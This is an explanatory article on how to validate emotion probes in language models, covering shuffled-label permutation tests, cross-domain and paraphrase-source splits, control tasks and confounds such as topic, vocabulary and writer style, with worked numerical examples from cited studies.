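# Shuffled-label, cross-domain and paraphrase controls for emotion probes in language models

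## What an emotion probe measures and what else could explain its score

An emotion probe is a simple classifier that predicts which emotion a text expresses from the numbers a language model computes while processing the text. To build one, researchers run texts with emotion labels through the model, record its internal numbers and train the classifier to predict the labels from those numbers, without changing the model. In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, Zhang and Zhong (2025) built such probes for seven models from the Qwen3 and LLaMA 3 families. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) derived a direction for each of 171 emotion words inside Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

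Texts that differ in emotion usually differ in other ways too. Frightening stories tend to have different settings and words from happy ones, and in some datasets they have a different writer. Any such property is a confound, meaning that it varies with the emotion label and could produce the probe's score by itself. To control for confounds and chance, researchers shuffle the labels, test the probe on a different domain from the one it was trained on, or split the texts by the source of their wording.

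### Activations, layers and pooling

A language model cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a list of numbers for each token at each of its layers. That list is the token's activation. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, has 28 layers and 3,072 numbers per activation. Before the first layer, at "layer 0", the list is only the token's embedding, a fixed vector that is the same wherever the token occurs. Each layer then adds to it. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, write this as

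$$h_t^{(l)} = h_t^{(l-1)} + a_t^{(l)} + m_t^{(l)}$$

where $h_t^{(l)}$ is the activation of token $t$ after layer $l$, $a$ is the output of the attention unit, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and $m$ is the output of the feed-forward unit, which works on one token at a time. The running sum $h$ is the residual stream, and most emotion probes take their activations from it.

A probe takes one vector, but a story has a vector for each token, so researchers must combine them or choose one. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026) averages over all tokens. Sofroniew and colleagues average from the 50th token on, by which point the emotion should be apparent. Tak and colleagues use only the last token, as do Zhang and Zhong, because attention lets it draw on everything before it.

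What a probe can pick up depends on whether it is given an average over tokens or only the last token. At layer 0, the average is an average of word embeddings, so it contains much of the text's vocabulary information. The last token at layer 0 contains nothing about the rest of the text, and Zhang and Zhong's probes for seven categories scored 14% there, which is chance. Three quarters of the way through Qwen3-4B they scored 80%, so by that depth the last token has gathered information from the others. The score doesn't show whether that information goes beyond vocabulary, because attention can carry information about words as easily as anything more abstract.

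A probe's score also depends on which layer it is trained on. In the smallest model Tak and colleagues tested, accuracy stopped rising after layer 10 of 16. Researchers therefore often fit a probe at every layer and report the best score.

### From activations to a direction

The simplest recipe is the difference of means. For an emotion $e$ among $K$ emotions, Khan and colleagues compute

$$v_e = \mu_e - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k \neq e}\mu_k$$

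where $\mu_e$ is the mean pooled activation over all texts with label $e$. The vector $v_e$ points from the average of the other emotions toward $e$, and it is the emotion direction. Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, subtract the mean over all emotions, $e$ included. With equally many texts per emotion this only shortens the vector, by the factor $(K-1)/K$, and leaves its direction alone. A new text with pooled activation $h$ gets the score $h \cdot v_e / \lVert v_e \rVert$, its projection onto the direction.

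Logistic regression instead searches for the weights that best separate the training texts. It models the probability of, say, fear as $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, with $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, and chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot h_i+b)}\right)+\tau\lVert w\rVert^2$$

Here $y_i$ is $+1$ for a fear text and $-1$ for any other, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. The fitted $w$ serves as the emotion direction.

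Neither recipe uses any information about emotion beyond the labels. The difference of means includes every average difference between the two sets of texts, so if the fear stories mention more trees, $v_e$ will partly represent trees. Logistic regression is more selective, but when two properties both predict the label, it tends to favor the one that varies more in the activations, which for a set of stories could well be the topic. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows this by rewriting the penalty in coordinates where every axis of variation has variance one. The penalty becomes $\tau\sum_k v_k^2/\lambda_k$, where $v_k$ is the weight on axis $k$ and $\lambda_k$ is the axis's original variance, so the same weight is penalized 25 times less on an axis with 25 times the variance.

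### Accuracy and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of held-out texts that the probe labels correctly, and it means little without the chance level, which is 10% for ten equally common emotions. AUROC needs no decision threshold. It is the probability that a random positive example outscores a random negative one:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr\left[s(x^+) > s(x^-)\right]$$

with ties counting half. Take 40 held-out fear stories and 40 anger stories. They form 1,600 pairs, and if the fear story has the higher score in 1,440 of them, the AUROC is 0.9. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. A value near 0 is not ignorance: the probe has ranked almost every pair the wrong way round, which takes just as much information as ranking them correctly. With more than two emotions, researchers usually compute one AUROC per emotion against the rest and average them.

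### Three claims that one score can seem to support

When someone writes that a model "represents fear", the phrase can cover any of these:

1. Decodability: a probe predicts the label "fear" from the activations of new texts better than chance.
2. Separate representation: the activations contain a signal for fear that persists when the words, topic and style change, and vanishes when the fear does.
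3. Use: the model's later computation depends on that signal, so that altering it alters the output.

A good held-out score shows only that emotion can be decoded from a model's activations. It doesn't show that the model uses that information because, as Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers*, researchers train the probe after the model, without taking into account what the model does with its activations. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer accesses. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers have to intervene, for example by adding an emotion direction to the activations and watching the output, as Sofroniew and colleagues did.

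Even if a model uses a direction, that direction may not represent the emotion separately from other content. A model could well rely on a direction that mixes fear with dark woods, and adding that direction would also change the output. The rival explanations below mostly concern whether the emotion is represented separately.

None of the three is a claim about felt experience, and even a perfect probe for fear would not show whether a model feels fear. Sofroniew and colleagues state that their findings do not imply that language models have any subjective experience of emotion, and Khan and colleagues define emotion vectors as directions associated with labelled content.

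### What else could produce a high score

A probe can score well because it has overfit. When an activation has more dimensions than there are training texts, a linear classifier can almost always fit the training labels perfectly, whatever the labels are. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained logistic regression on an image network's activations, using 100 training images per concept. It separated the training images perfectly for all 148 concepts but averaged 81% on new images. Testing on held-out data exposes most overfitting, but small test sets and picking the best-scoring layer can still inflate the result. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, Yen (2026) tested a probe for factual conflict on 170 short claims and got an AUROC of 0.98 at one layer and 0.53 at another. At the layer with 0.98, randomly drawn directions scored from 0.09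 to 0.91.

An emotion probe can score well by picking up cues in the words of a story, such as "terrified". A text-only baseline, a classifier that gets the words but not the activations, measures how well such cues predict the emotion on their own. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) tested one on stories by a language model that was instructed never to name the emotion or use a direct synonym. The paper represented each story by the average of static word vectors, which assign every word one fixed vector regardless of context. Difference-of-means directions on these averages separated each of twelve emotions from the other eleven at an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88, on topics absent from training. A story written without the word "desperate" can still describe an arrest, a lost job or a wife leaving, and the vocabulary of those events remains a cue. Word associations are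 therefore enough to score about 0.85 on such stories, though this does not show that language models hold nothing more.

The topic of a whole text can also explain an emotion probe's score. The best illustration again comes from images. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues collected pictures that a probe had mistaken for a given concept, such as a horse, and used them as the positive examples for a new probe, whose training set contained no horses. Across 148 concepts, these new probes averaged 74%, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for chance. Features that merely accompany a concept were therefore enough to achieve about three quarters of the ordinary probes' margin over chance. That fraction can't be assumed to hold for emotions in text, but there is no obvious reason why text would be free of the problem.

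A probe's score could also reflect the writer's style, which is easier to overlook. Zhang and Zhong's corpus combines natural Reddit comments with comments that a language model rewrote or invented, in proportions that differ by emotion. Such machine-produced texts make up 77% of the fear category but 42% of the anger category. A classifier that detected only whether a text was machine-produced would separate fear from anger with an AUROC of $0.5 + (0.77-0.42)/2$, or about 0.68. A test set drawn from the same mixture cannot reveal this problem. It is unknown whether the probes relied on this difference in style.

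The last alternative explanation is that near-copies of the same text appear in both the training and test sets. Datasets often contain several versions of one text, and if a random split separates them, the probe can score well by recognising the text. Yen's training data consisted of pairs of near-identical examples with opposite labels, so this leak lowered the score. Held-out accuracy at one layer was 0.244 when a random split broke up the pairs and 0.56 when it kept them together. Paraphrases of an emotional text normally share its label, so the leak would inflate the score.

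### The three controls

In the shuffled-label control, researchers randomly shuffle the labels among the texts and repeat the whole analysis many times. *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* (Ojala and Garriga, 2010) describes this procedure as a test of whether a classifier has found real class structure. The range of scores from these shuffled runs is the shuffled-label null. If the real score is far outside that range, as measured by a permutation p-value, this is evidence that chance and overfitting don't explain it.

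A cross-domain split tests a probe on topics, datasets or kinds of text that are absent from training. The score should drop on these texts if the probe depends on the training topics, but not if it depends on the emotion.

A paraphrase-source split assigns texts to training or test by where their wording comes from. Researchers can keep all rewordings of one original on the same side, so that the probe isn't tested on near-copies of its training texts. They can also train on one writer's texts and test on another's, which guards against a high score that comes from the writer's style.

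Control tasks are related to label shuffling but serve a different purpose. They give each word a fixed random label, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which label goes with which word.

### Two hundred offices and two hundred forests

Suppose a researcher has 200 anger stories, all set in offices, and 200 fear stories, all set in forests. The researcher trains a probe on 320 of the stories and tests it on the other 80. Suppose also that the probe responds only to the setting, scoring forests high and offices low.

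On this random split the AUROC is near 1, since every held-out fear story has a forest in it.

Next the researcher shuffles the labels. About half of the forest stories are now labeled "anger", and about half of the office stories "fear". The setting, emotion, length and other features of the stories no longer predict the label. The refitted probes score about 0.5 on average, and with 80 held-out stories most single shuffles give scores between roughly 0.4 and 0.6.

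The next test uses new stories set in kitchens and on beaches, with anger and fear equally common in each place. These stories contain no offices or forests, so the original probe scores about 0.5. The balance is essential because if the new fear stories all happened in parks and the new anger stories in shops, a park might resemble a forest closely enough to raise the score above 0.5.

Finally, the researcher swaps the settings, so that anger happens in forests and fear in offices. The probe now ranks nearly every pair in the wrong order, so the AUROC falls to near 0.

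Real probes need not be this pure. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, treats the general case with a target property $T$ and a nuisance property $N$, each either 0 or 1, and scores that mix them as $T + \alpha N$. Let $T = 1$ stand for fear and $N = 1$ for a forest. Leaving out noise, the four tests then give these AUROCs:

| Test | Setting only ($N$) | Emotion only ($T$) | Mostly emotion ($T + 0.5N$) | Mostly setting ($T + 2N$) |
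|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shuffled labels, refitted, on average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Settings new to both emotions | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Swapped settings | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The shuffled-label row has the same score in every column, so passing the shuffle does not exclude topic. Shuffling breaks the labels' link to emotion and their link to setting at the same time. The gap between 1 and 0.5 shows that something in the stories goes with the labels, but that could be the setting, such as a forest. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports that shuffling lowered the AUROC of probes for the correctness of medical answers from 0.71–0.77 to an average of 0.488, and concludes that the probe reads correctness and "not spurious structure". The same reasoning would lead to a false conclusion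 about the office stories.

Klein trained probes to detect sentiment about service in restaurant reviews, using training data in which sentiment about food matched it 90% of the time. On Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.966 on data with the same correlation. The probes within 0.01 of that score fell to between 0.44 and 0.69 on reviews where food and service sentiment disagreed. The philosophical paper *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes a similar failure. Probes that separated true from false statements in a LLaMA model did much worse on negated versions of the statements, and some fell below chance.

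The $T + 0.5N$ probe passes every test in the table but still responds to forests. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and the $0.5N$ term is too small to change that order. Detecting the response to forests requires changing only the setting and measuring how far the score moves. Klein applied this method to reviews, with edits that reversed the opinion of the food but kept the opinion of the service. Among probes statistically equivalent to the best one for Qwen2.5-7B, the edits shifted the service score by 54% to 83% of the distance between the two service classes. For the invented stories, the same test would move a frightened character from the forest to an office, keep the fear intact, and measure how much the score changes.

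## Shuffled labels and ten emotions in Llama 3.2

In October 2026, Bollepally and colleagues compared emotion probes for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a shuffled-label run, a word-count classifier and two other simple classifiers, all on the same texts. The texts came from EmpatheticDialogues, a crowdsourced collection of about 25,000 conversations covering 32 emotions. The researchers chose ten emotions (afraid, angry, anxious, devastated, furious, grateful, hopeful, lonely, sad and terrified) and sampled 400 short descriptions of situations for each. Some descriptions name a feeling, as in one "afraid" text that begins "I was scared when I saw a mountain lion". Others give only an event. The full text of one "devastated" example is "Passing of my mother."

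For each text, they averaged the activations over its tokens, and they trained separate probes on the embeddings and on each of the 28 layers. A single random split put 320 texts per emotion in the training set and 80 in the test set. They chose the layer and the penalty strength by five-fold cross-validation, dividing the training texts into five parts, training on four, scoring on the fifth, and rotating. They selected layer 11, and then scored the chosen probe once on the 800 test texts.

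The probes were dense and sparse logistic regressions. The dense version penalizes squared weights, while the sparse version penalizes their absolute values, which pushes many weights to exactly zero (63.4% at layer 11). The word-count baseline is a logistic regression on TF-IDF features, which are word counts scaled down for words that occur in many texts. The nearest-centroid classifier assigns a text to the emotion whose average training activation is closest to the text's own.

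| Classifier | Test accuracy | Correct out of 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 10.0% | 80 |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6% | 85 |
| Nearest centroid, selected layer | 52.1% | 417 |
| Dense probe on the embeddings | 54.5% | 436 |
| Word counts (TF-IDF) | 54.6% | 437 |
| Sparse probe, layer 11 | 60.9% | 487 |
| Dense probe, layer 11 | 63.6% | 509 |

With 800 test texts, an accuracy of $a$ has a standard error of

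$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{800}}$$

The standard error is 1.7 percentage points for the layer-11 dense probe, so its 95% interval runs from about 60% to 67%. At chance, the standard error is 1.06 points. The shuffled run's five extra correct answers are therefore consistent with chance, while the real probe is about 50 standard errors above chance.

The shuffle rules out the fitting procedure alone as the source of the 63.6%. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which also shuffles only the training labels, says this control addresses label balance as well. If 90% of the texts were sad, a probe that always answered "sad" would score 90%, and so would most probes trained on shuffled labels. Bollepally and colleagues had already ruled out this explanation by giving every emotion the same number of texts. After a shuffle, no emotion name has an advantage over any other,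 so the expected score is exactly 10%. A result near 10% was almost certain in advance and mainly confirms that the code works.

### How far the words go

Word counts are a much tougher comparison, reaching 83% of the dense probe's margin over chance (44.6 of 53.6 points). The probe on the embeddings, which uses the average of the word vectors and nothing the layers compute, got one fewer text right than the word counts did.

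The layer-11 probe classified 72 more texts correctly than the word-count classifier, a lead of 9 points. The standard error of the difference would be 2.4 points if the two scores were independent, and it is probably smaller because both classifiers were tested on the same texts. So the lead is real, at least for this split. Something the model computes in its first 11 layers makes emotion easier to decode than it is from word counts.

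A probe can beat the word counts without detecting emotion. None of the words in "Passing of my mother" is especially sad by itself, and a reader needs context to tell that the text is about a death. A probe that recognized the topic, bereavement, and linked it to the label "devastated" would beat the word counts on such a text.

The paper's pairwise comparisons are also inconclusive. Activations separated furious from grateful texts with 98.0% accuracy, against 87.5% for word counts, but separated afraid from terrified texts with only 60.3% accuracy, against 61.4% for word counts. Word counts thus show much the same difference between easy and hard pairs as activations do. Bollepally and colleagues take this difference as a sign that the model's internal structure reflects how the emotions are related, but people may simply describe similar events when they write about being afraid and being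 terrified.

More training data would probably not raise the probe's score by much. It scored 58.7% with 80 training texts per emotion, 63.2% with 240 and 63.6% with 320. The word-count classifier might improve more, since it can use only words that occurred in training. If it did, the probe's 9-point lead would shrink.

### Centroids and emotion directions

The nearest-centroid score matters because this classifier is the closest relative of the directions that the paper uses later. Each of those directions is an emotion's mean activation minus the overall mean, $d_e=\mu_e-\mu$. For a text with activation $h$, the squared distance to a centroid is

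$$\lVert h-\mu_e\rVert^2=\lVert h-\mu\rVert^2-2(h-\mu)\cdot d_e+\lVert d_e\rVert^2$$

The first term is the same for every emotion, so the nearest centroid belongs to the emotion with the largest value of $(h-\mu)\cdot d_e-\tfrac12\lVert d_e\rVert^2$. This value measures how far the text lies along the emotion direction, with a correction for the direction's length. The match isn't exact, because the paper standardized the activations before computing the centroids.

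This classifier got 20 fewer texts right than word counts did. The gap is about one standard error, which suggests that the classifier does no better than word counts. The directions themselves performed similarly on another set of 200 texts, the opening lines of conversations. The correct emotion's direction had the highest cosine similarity for 50.5% of them.

Emotion accounts for only a small part of the variation in these activations. Even at layer 13, where the separation was greatest, the scatter between emotions was less than 9% of the scatter within them. Logistic regression can fit weights that cancel some of the irrelevant variation, which a difference of means cannot do.

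The same weakness affects the paper's other results. Bollepally and colleagues call a token "emotion-related" if its layer-11 activation has a cosine similarity of at least 0.10 with the emotion's direction, and they report that such tokens receive 1.89 times as much attention as the user's other tokens. They say this defines the tokens by the model's internal geometry and not by surface word cues. But the attention analysis uses the mean-based directions, and only the logistic probe beat the word counts. The accuracies are no evidence that the mean-based directions pick out more than vocabulary does.

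### The permutation test, step by step

Bollepally and colleagues report one shuffled score. A permutation test uses many shuffles to measure how much the score varies by luck:

1. Run the whole analysis with the real labels and record the score $T_{\mathrm{obs}}$.
2. Randomly permute the labels among the texts, leaving the activations as they are.
3. Refit the probe, repeat every other step of the analysis, and record the new score.
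4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are $B$ shuffled scores.
5. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as $T_{\mathrm{obs}}$. Call this number $b$ and compute

$$p=\frac{1+b}{1+B}$$

If the labels are unrelated to the activations, the real labeling is one more random arrangement, and $T_{\mathrm{obs}}$ is equally likely to take any rank among the $B+1$ scores. The chance that it lands in the top $k$ is $k/(B+1)$, which is why the formula counts the real score along with the shuffled ones. If four of 999 shuffled scores match or beat the real score, $p$ is 5/1,000.

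With $B$ shuffles, the formula can't give a $p$ below $1/(B+1)$. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of how language models change during training, used 20 shuffles per category, so its smallest possible $p$ was 1/21, or about 0.048. A single shuffle can't give a $p$ below 1/2. This limit hardly matters for the ten emotions, because 63.6% is so far above 10%, but a probe that scored 14% would need the full test. The 1.06-point standard error might be too small for judging such a score, because one accidental feature of a shuffled probe can push many test texts of the same emotion toward the same answer.

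Step 3 requires refitting the probe. A faster method keeps the fitted probe and shuffles only the test labels. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) explains that the faster method tests whether this particular classifier beats chance, while refitting tests whether any classifier trained this way could. Claims about what a layer contains call for the second test. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) simulated the effect of skipping the refit for a probe that looks for benchmark texts a model has trained on. In data with no effect, a method that resampled the texts but kept the probe fixed reported an effect up to 8.7% of the time, compared with 2.0–2.5% for a permutation test with refitting.

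Refitting need not be slow. Braun uses ridge regression, which fits the labels (coded as $+1$ and $-1$) by least squares with a penalty on squared weights. If the rows of $X$ are the training activations and $y$ holds their labels, the prediction for a new text with activation $x$ is

$$\hat y(x)=x^\top\left(X^\top X+\lambda I\right)^{-1}X^\top y$$

Here $\lambda$ is the penalty strength and $I$ is the identity matrix. Everything to the left of $y$ depends only on the activations, so a researcher can compute it once and multiply it by each new set of shuffled labels, whereas logistic regression must be refitted for each set. Braun estimates that 1,000 shuffles over 24 layers, with 1,000 texts in each class, take seconds on a laptop.

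### Repeating the search inside every shuffle

A shuffled score is comparable with the real one only if both come from the same procedure, which often includes a search. For the dense probe, Bollepally and colleagues tried nine penalty strengths at 29 levels with five folds each, which makes 1,305 fits before the final one. Repeating that search for 1,000 shuffles would take about 1.3 million fits. They kept the test texts out of the search, so the choice of layer didn't inflate the test accuracy of 63.6%, but it could have inflated the same probe's cross-validated accuracy of 65.6%.

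Many researchers instead score every layer on the test texts and report the best. The highest of many lucky scores is higher than a typical one. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, work out the size of this effect for comparisons between the layers of two networks, and the same mathematics applies to probes. Let each of $M$ scores have mean $\mu$ when there is nothing to find, and let its chance of exceeding $\mu$ by $t$ or more be at most $e^{-t^2/2\sigma^2}$. The chance that at least one of them does so is at most the sum of the separate chances:

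$$\Pr\left[\max_\ell S_\ell-\mu\ge t\right]\le M e^{-t^2/2\sigma^2}$$

The expected maximum therefore exceeds $\mu$ by at most a constant times $\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$. For 29 independent layers that each score 10% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.06 points, the expected best score is about 12%. Neighboring layers hold similar activations, so in practice the expected best score is lower.

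Shuffled-label scores can be well above chance in smaller datasets. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, trained probes on four Polish language models to separate 42 famous names from 42 invented ones, and reselected the best layer for each shuffle. The shuffled AUROCs averaged about 0.65, and their 95th percentiles, which a real score has to beat, ranged from 0.721 to 0.742. An AUROC of 0.7 would therefore miss the threshold despite being well above 0.5. The real probes scored 0.99 to 1.00, far above the threshold.

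The medical study *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* averages its shuffled-label score over all layers (0.488) but reports its real scores for the best layer, so the two aren't directly comparable. The shuffled probes reached 0.622 at their best layer, while the real probes scored 0.733 to 0.802 on textbook-style questions. The real probes still score higher, but by roughly half the margin that 0.488 suggests.

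Alve (2026), in *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, shows how often the mistake leads to a false finding. In simulated data with no effect, an analyst tried eight classifiers and kept the best. A test with a nominal error rate of 5% reported an effect 24% of the time when the shuffles refitted only the winner, but 4% of the time when every shuffle repeated the selection among all eight. These rates are rough because they come from 25 to 30 simulated datasets per setting. They differ because repeating the search raised the 95th percentile of the shuffled AUROCs from 0.667 to 0.719.

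Each shuffle should also use the same permuted labels at every layer. *One Mistake, Three Layers* (2026), which probes a network's layers for pockets in proteins, counts a signal as present only if it exceeds its threshold at five layers in a row. In real activations, a score that is high by chance at one layer tends to come with high scores at the next. Shuffling separately for each layer would remove this correlation and make long chance runs look rarer than they are. For a best-layer score, separate shuffles would instead set the threshold too high, because they create more independent chances of a high score.

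Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, searched for a division between layers rather than a probe. The study compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 2 models at three sizes. At each layer, Hollowell measured how much tuning changed the model's readings on 171 emotion directions, then correlated these profiles of 171 shifts for all pairs of layers. Hollowell then searched for the depth that best divides the layers into an early and a late group, scoring each division by the average correlation between layers in the same group minus the average between layers in different groups.

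The best division will show some difference even if depth is irrelevant, so Hollowell shuffled the layer labels and repeated the search 2,000 times. Shuffling keeps all the correlations but scrambles the order of the layers.

| Gemma 2 model | Observed difference | Largest of 2,000 shuffles | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 0.620 | 0.683 | 0.0010 |
| 9B | 0.386 | 0.322 | 0.0005 |
| 27B | 0.605 | 0.416 | 0.0005 |

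At 2B, one shuffle beat the real order, so $p=2/2{,}001$. The largest shuffled values show how high a value the search can produce from a meaningless order. Another null, which used random vectors in place of the shifts, never exceeded 0.051 and would have been much easier to beat. Hollowell concludes that early and late layers differ by more than the search alone would produce, but doesn't claim to have located the boundary between them.

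A significance test needs to account for the uncertainty in estimated corrections, just as it does for searches. Braun subtracted a baseline from each probe score and at first treated that baseline as exact, which gave one result a $p$ of 0.0075. But the baseline was estimated from a random split of the texts, and when Braun added its variance to the null distribution, $p$ rose to 0.0745.

### Shuffling groups of texts

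Shuffling labels text by text assumes that the texts are independent. Suppose a researcher has 20 anger stories and 20 fear stories each reworded 20 times. The resulting 800 texts have only 40 separately chosen labels. A test set containing all the versions of eight stories has 160 texts. If those texts were independent, the standard error at 50% accuracy would be 4 points, and a score of 65% would look like strong evidence. But if the probe tends to classify all versions of a story correctly or all incorrectly, the test set behaves more like eight texts, and a score of 65% is unremarkable because the standard error is nearly 18 points.

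The solution is to shuffle the labels among the 40 stories and give all versions of a story the same new label. Alve tested this approach on simulated recordings from wearable sensors, in which each participant contributes 8 to 30 stretches of data but has only one diagnosis. When the data contained no effect, a test that treated the stretches as independent gave a false positive in 70–80% of the simulated datasets, and adding participants didn't help. Shuffling the labels among participants, with all of a participant's stretches getting the same label, reduced the rate to 2.5–10%.

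Any other step that uses the labels must also use the shuffled ones. Researchers often build cross-validation folds so that each has the same mix of labels. When Alve kept the folds built from the real labels, the shuffled AUROCs averaged 0.471, which is too low a baseline for judging the real score. Rebuilding the folds for every shuffle brought the average to about 0.5.

The test has little power when there are few groups. Three anger stories and three fear stories allow only 20 ways of assigning the labels, so $p$ can't go below 0.05 however many rewordings there are. The ten-emotion study has enough groups to avoid this problem. But if some crowdworkers wrote several of its 4,000 descriptions, those descriptions are not fully independent either, and the standard errors above are somewhat too small.

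### What a shuffle destroys

As with the office and forest stories, shuffling the labels removes their link to topic, vocabulary and style as well as to emotion, so a probe can pass the test by relying on any of these.

In the clearest demonstration, *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (Zare, 2026) trained probes to tell which dataset a brain recording came from, which has no diagnostic value. The AUROC was 1.000 for all five networks tested, and with shuffled labels it averaged between 0.488 and 0.506, so the probes easily pass the shuffled-label control. If one dataset contained mostly patients and the other mostly healthy people, a probe for the disease could pass the same control by recognizing the dataset.

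Emotion studies have the same problem. Hollowell fitted a map from the emotion directions of one Gemma model to those of another. The map beat all 10,000 shuffles of the emotion names, but simple word counts did about as well on a version of the task with separate story topics. In the ten-emotion study, the word-count classifier would easily pass a shuffle test, since its score of 54.6% is about 42 standard errors above chance.

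A restricted shuffle can keep the labels' link to one of these properties and break the rest. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses one for probes that predict success on a task from activations at different positions in a model's written reasoning. Some positions have higher success rates than others, so a probe could score well by recognizing the position. The paper shuffles the success labels only among activations from the same position, which leaves each position's success rate unchanged. Probes refitted on the shuffled labels can still use the position, so the real probe has to outperform them. *Learning to Read Out* similarly shuffles labels only among tokens of similar frequency, length and type.

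For emotion probes, the equivalent is to shuffle labels within each topic. Suppose 80% of fear stories are set in forests and 20% in offices, with the proportions reversed for anger stories. A probe that responds only to the setting ranks a fear story above an anger story whenever the fear story is set in a forest and the anger story in an office, which happens in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs. The settings match in another 32% of pairs, and these ties count half, so the probe's AUROC is 0.80. Probes refitted after an ordinary shuffle score around 0.5, so the original probe passes. If the researcher instead shuffles the emotion labels separately within the forest stories and within the office stories, 80% of the forest stories still have the label "fear". The refitted probes then also score about 0.80, and the original probe fails.

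Such a shuffle controls only for properties that the researcher has recorded for every text, and it needs texts with different emotion labels within each topic. If all the fear stories are set in forests and all the anger stories in offices, shuffling within settings leaves every label unchanged. The null score then equals the real score, and no reshuffling of those stories can separate the effect of emotion from the effect of setting.

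## Random labels that stay attached to a word or a text

An ordinary shuffle gives every example its own random label, so nothing a probe learns in training can help it on the test set. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) instead uses random labels that a probe can learn. The paper studies part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe takes the activation for one word in a sentence and predicts which of 45 tags, such as noun or verb, applies to that word. A probe could do well by memorizing that "table" is usually a noun, even if the model represented nothing about the sentence's grammar.

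To measure how well a probe can memorize words, Hewitt and Liang drew one random tag $C(v)$ for each word $v$ in the vocabulary and used it wherever the word occurs. A sentence with words $x_1,\ldots,x_T$ then has the labels $C(x_1),\ldots,C(x_T)$, and "table" might count as an adverb throughout the training and test data. These tags have nothing to do with grammar. A probe can predict them only by identifying the word from its activation and remembering the word's tag, which is impossible for words that never occur in training. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task, and they define a probe's selectivity as

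$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}$$

They used nearly 40,000 sentences to train probes on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model with two layers that take context into account.

| Probe | Real tags | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
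| The same network with dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real labels, but their accuracies on the control labels differ by more than 20 points. The large network's 0.1-point lead over the linear probe on the real labels could therefore come from its greater capacity to memorize. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes, but it made the network slightly less selective.

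Shuffling labels example by example would not have revealed these differences. Each occurrence of "table" would get a separate random tag, so no probe could score higher on the test set than one that always guesses the most common tag. A large network might memorize all the shuffled training labels, but its test score would not show it.

### Objections and replies

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that control tasks do not resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so context never matters. The best solution to such a task is a lookup table that returns the tag a word had in training and guesses the most common tag for new words. They also ask why a probe should be penalized for memorizing, given that people learn much of a language word by word.

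They also reject the distinction that motivates selectivity, between activations that encode grammar and a probe that has learned the task. They treat probing as estimating the mutual information between the label $T$ and the activation $R$, or how much knowing $R$ reduces uncertainty about $T$. A probe's expected loss on unseen data gives a lower bound on this quantity, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. They therefore argue that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex it is.

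Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the distinction by splitting the probe's loss into three terms:

$$H(p,q)=H(T)-I(T;R)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q)$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activation, $I(T;R)$ is the mutual information, and the last term measures how far the probe's predictions $q$ are from the true probabilities $p$. The last term is never negative, so a low loss always requires high mutual information. Zhu and Rudzicz argue that a low loss can come either from high mutual information or from a probe that has learned the task well. Learning the task well makes the last term small, which can explain why one probe beats another on the same activations, but not how a probe could succeed on activations that contain no information about the label.

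Mutual information has a drawback of its own, which Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge. A model computes its activations from the text, so they can't contain more information about the label than the text does. By this measure, a probe that finds fear in a model's activations has found only what was already in the story. A text and its activations can still differ in how easy the information is to extract, and Pimentel and colleagues call for a rigorous way to measure that.

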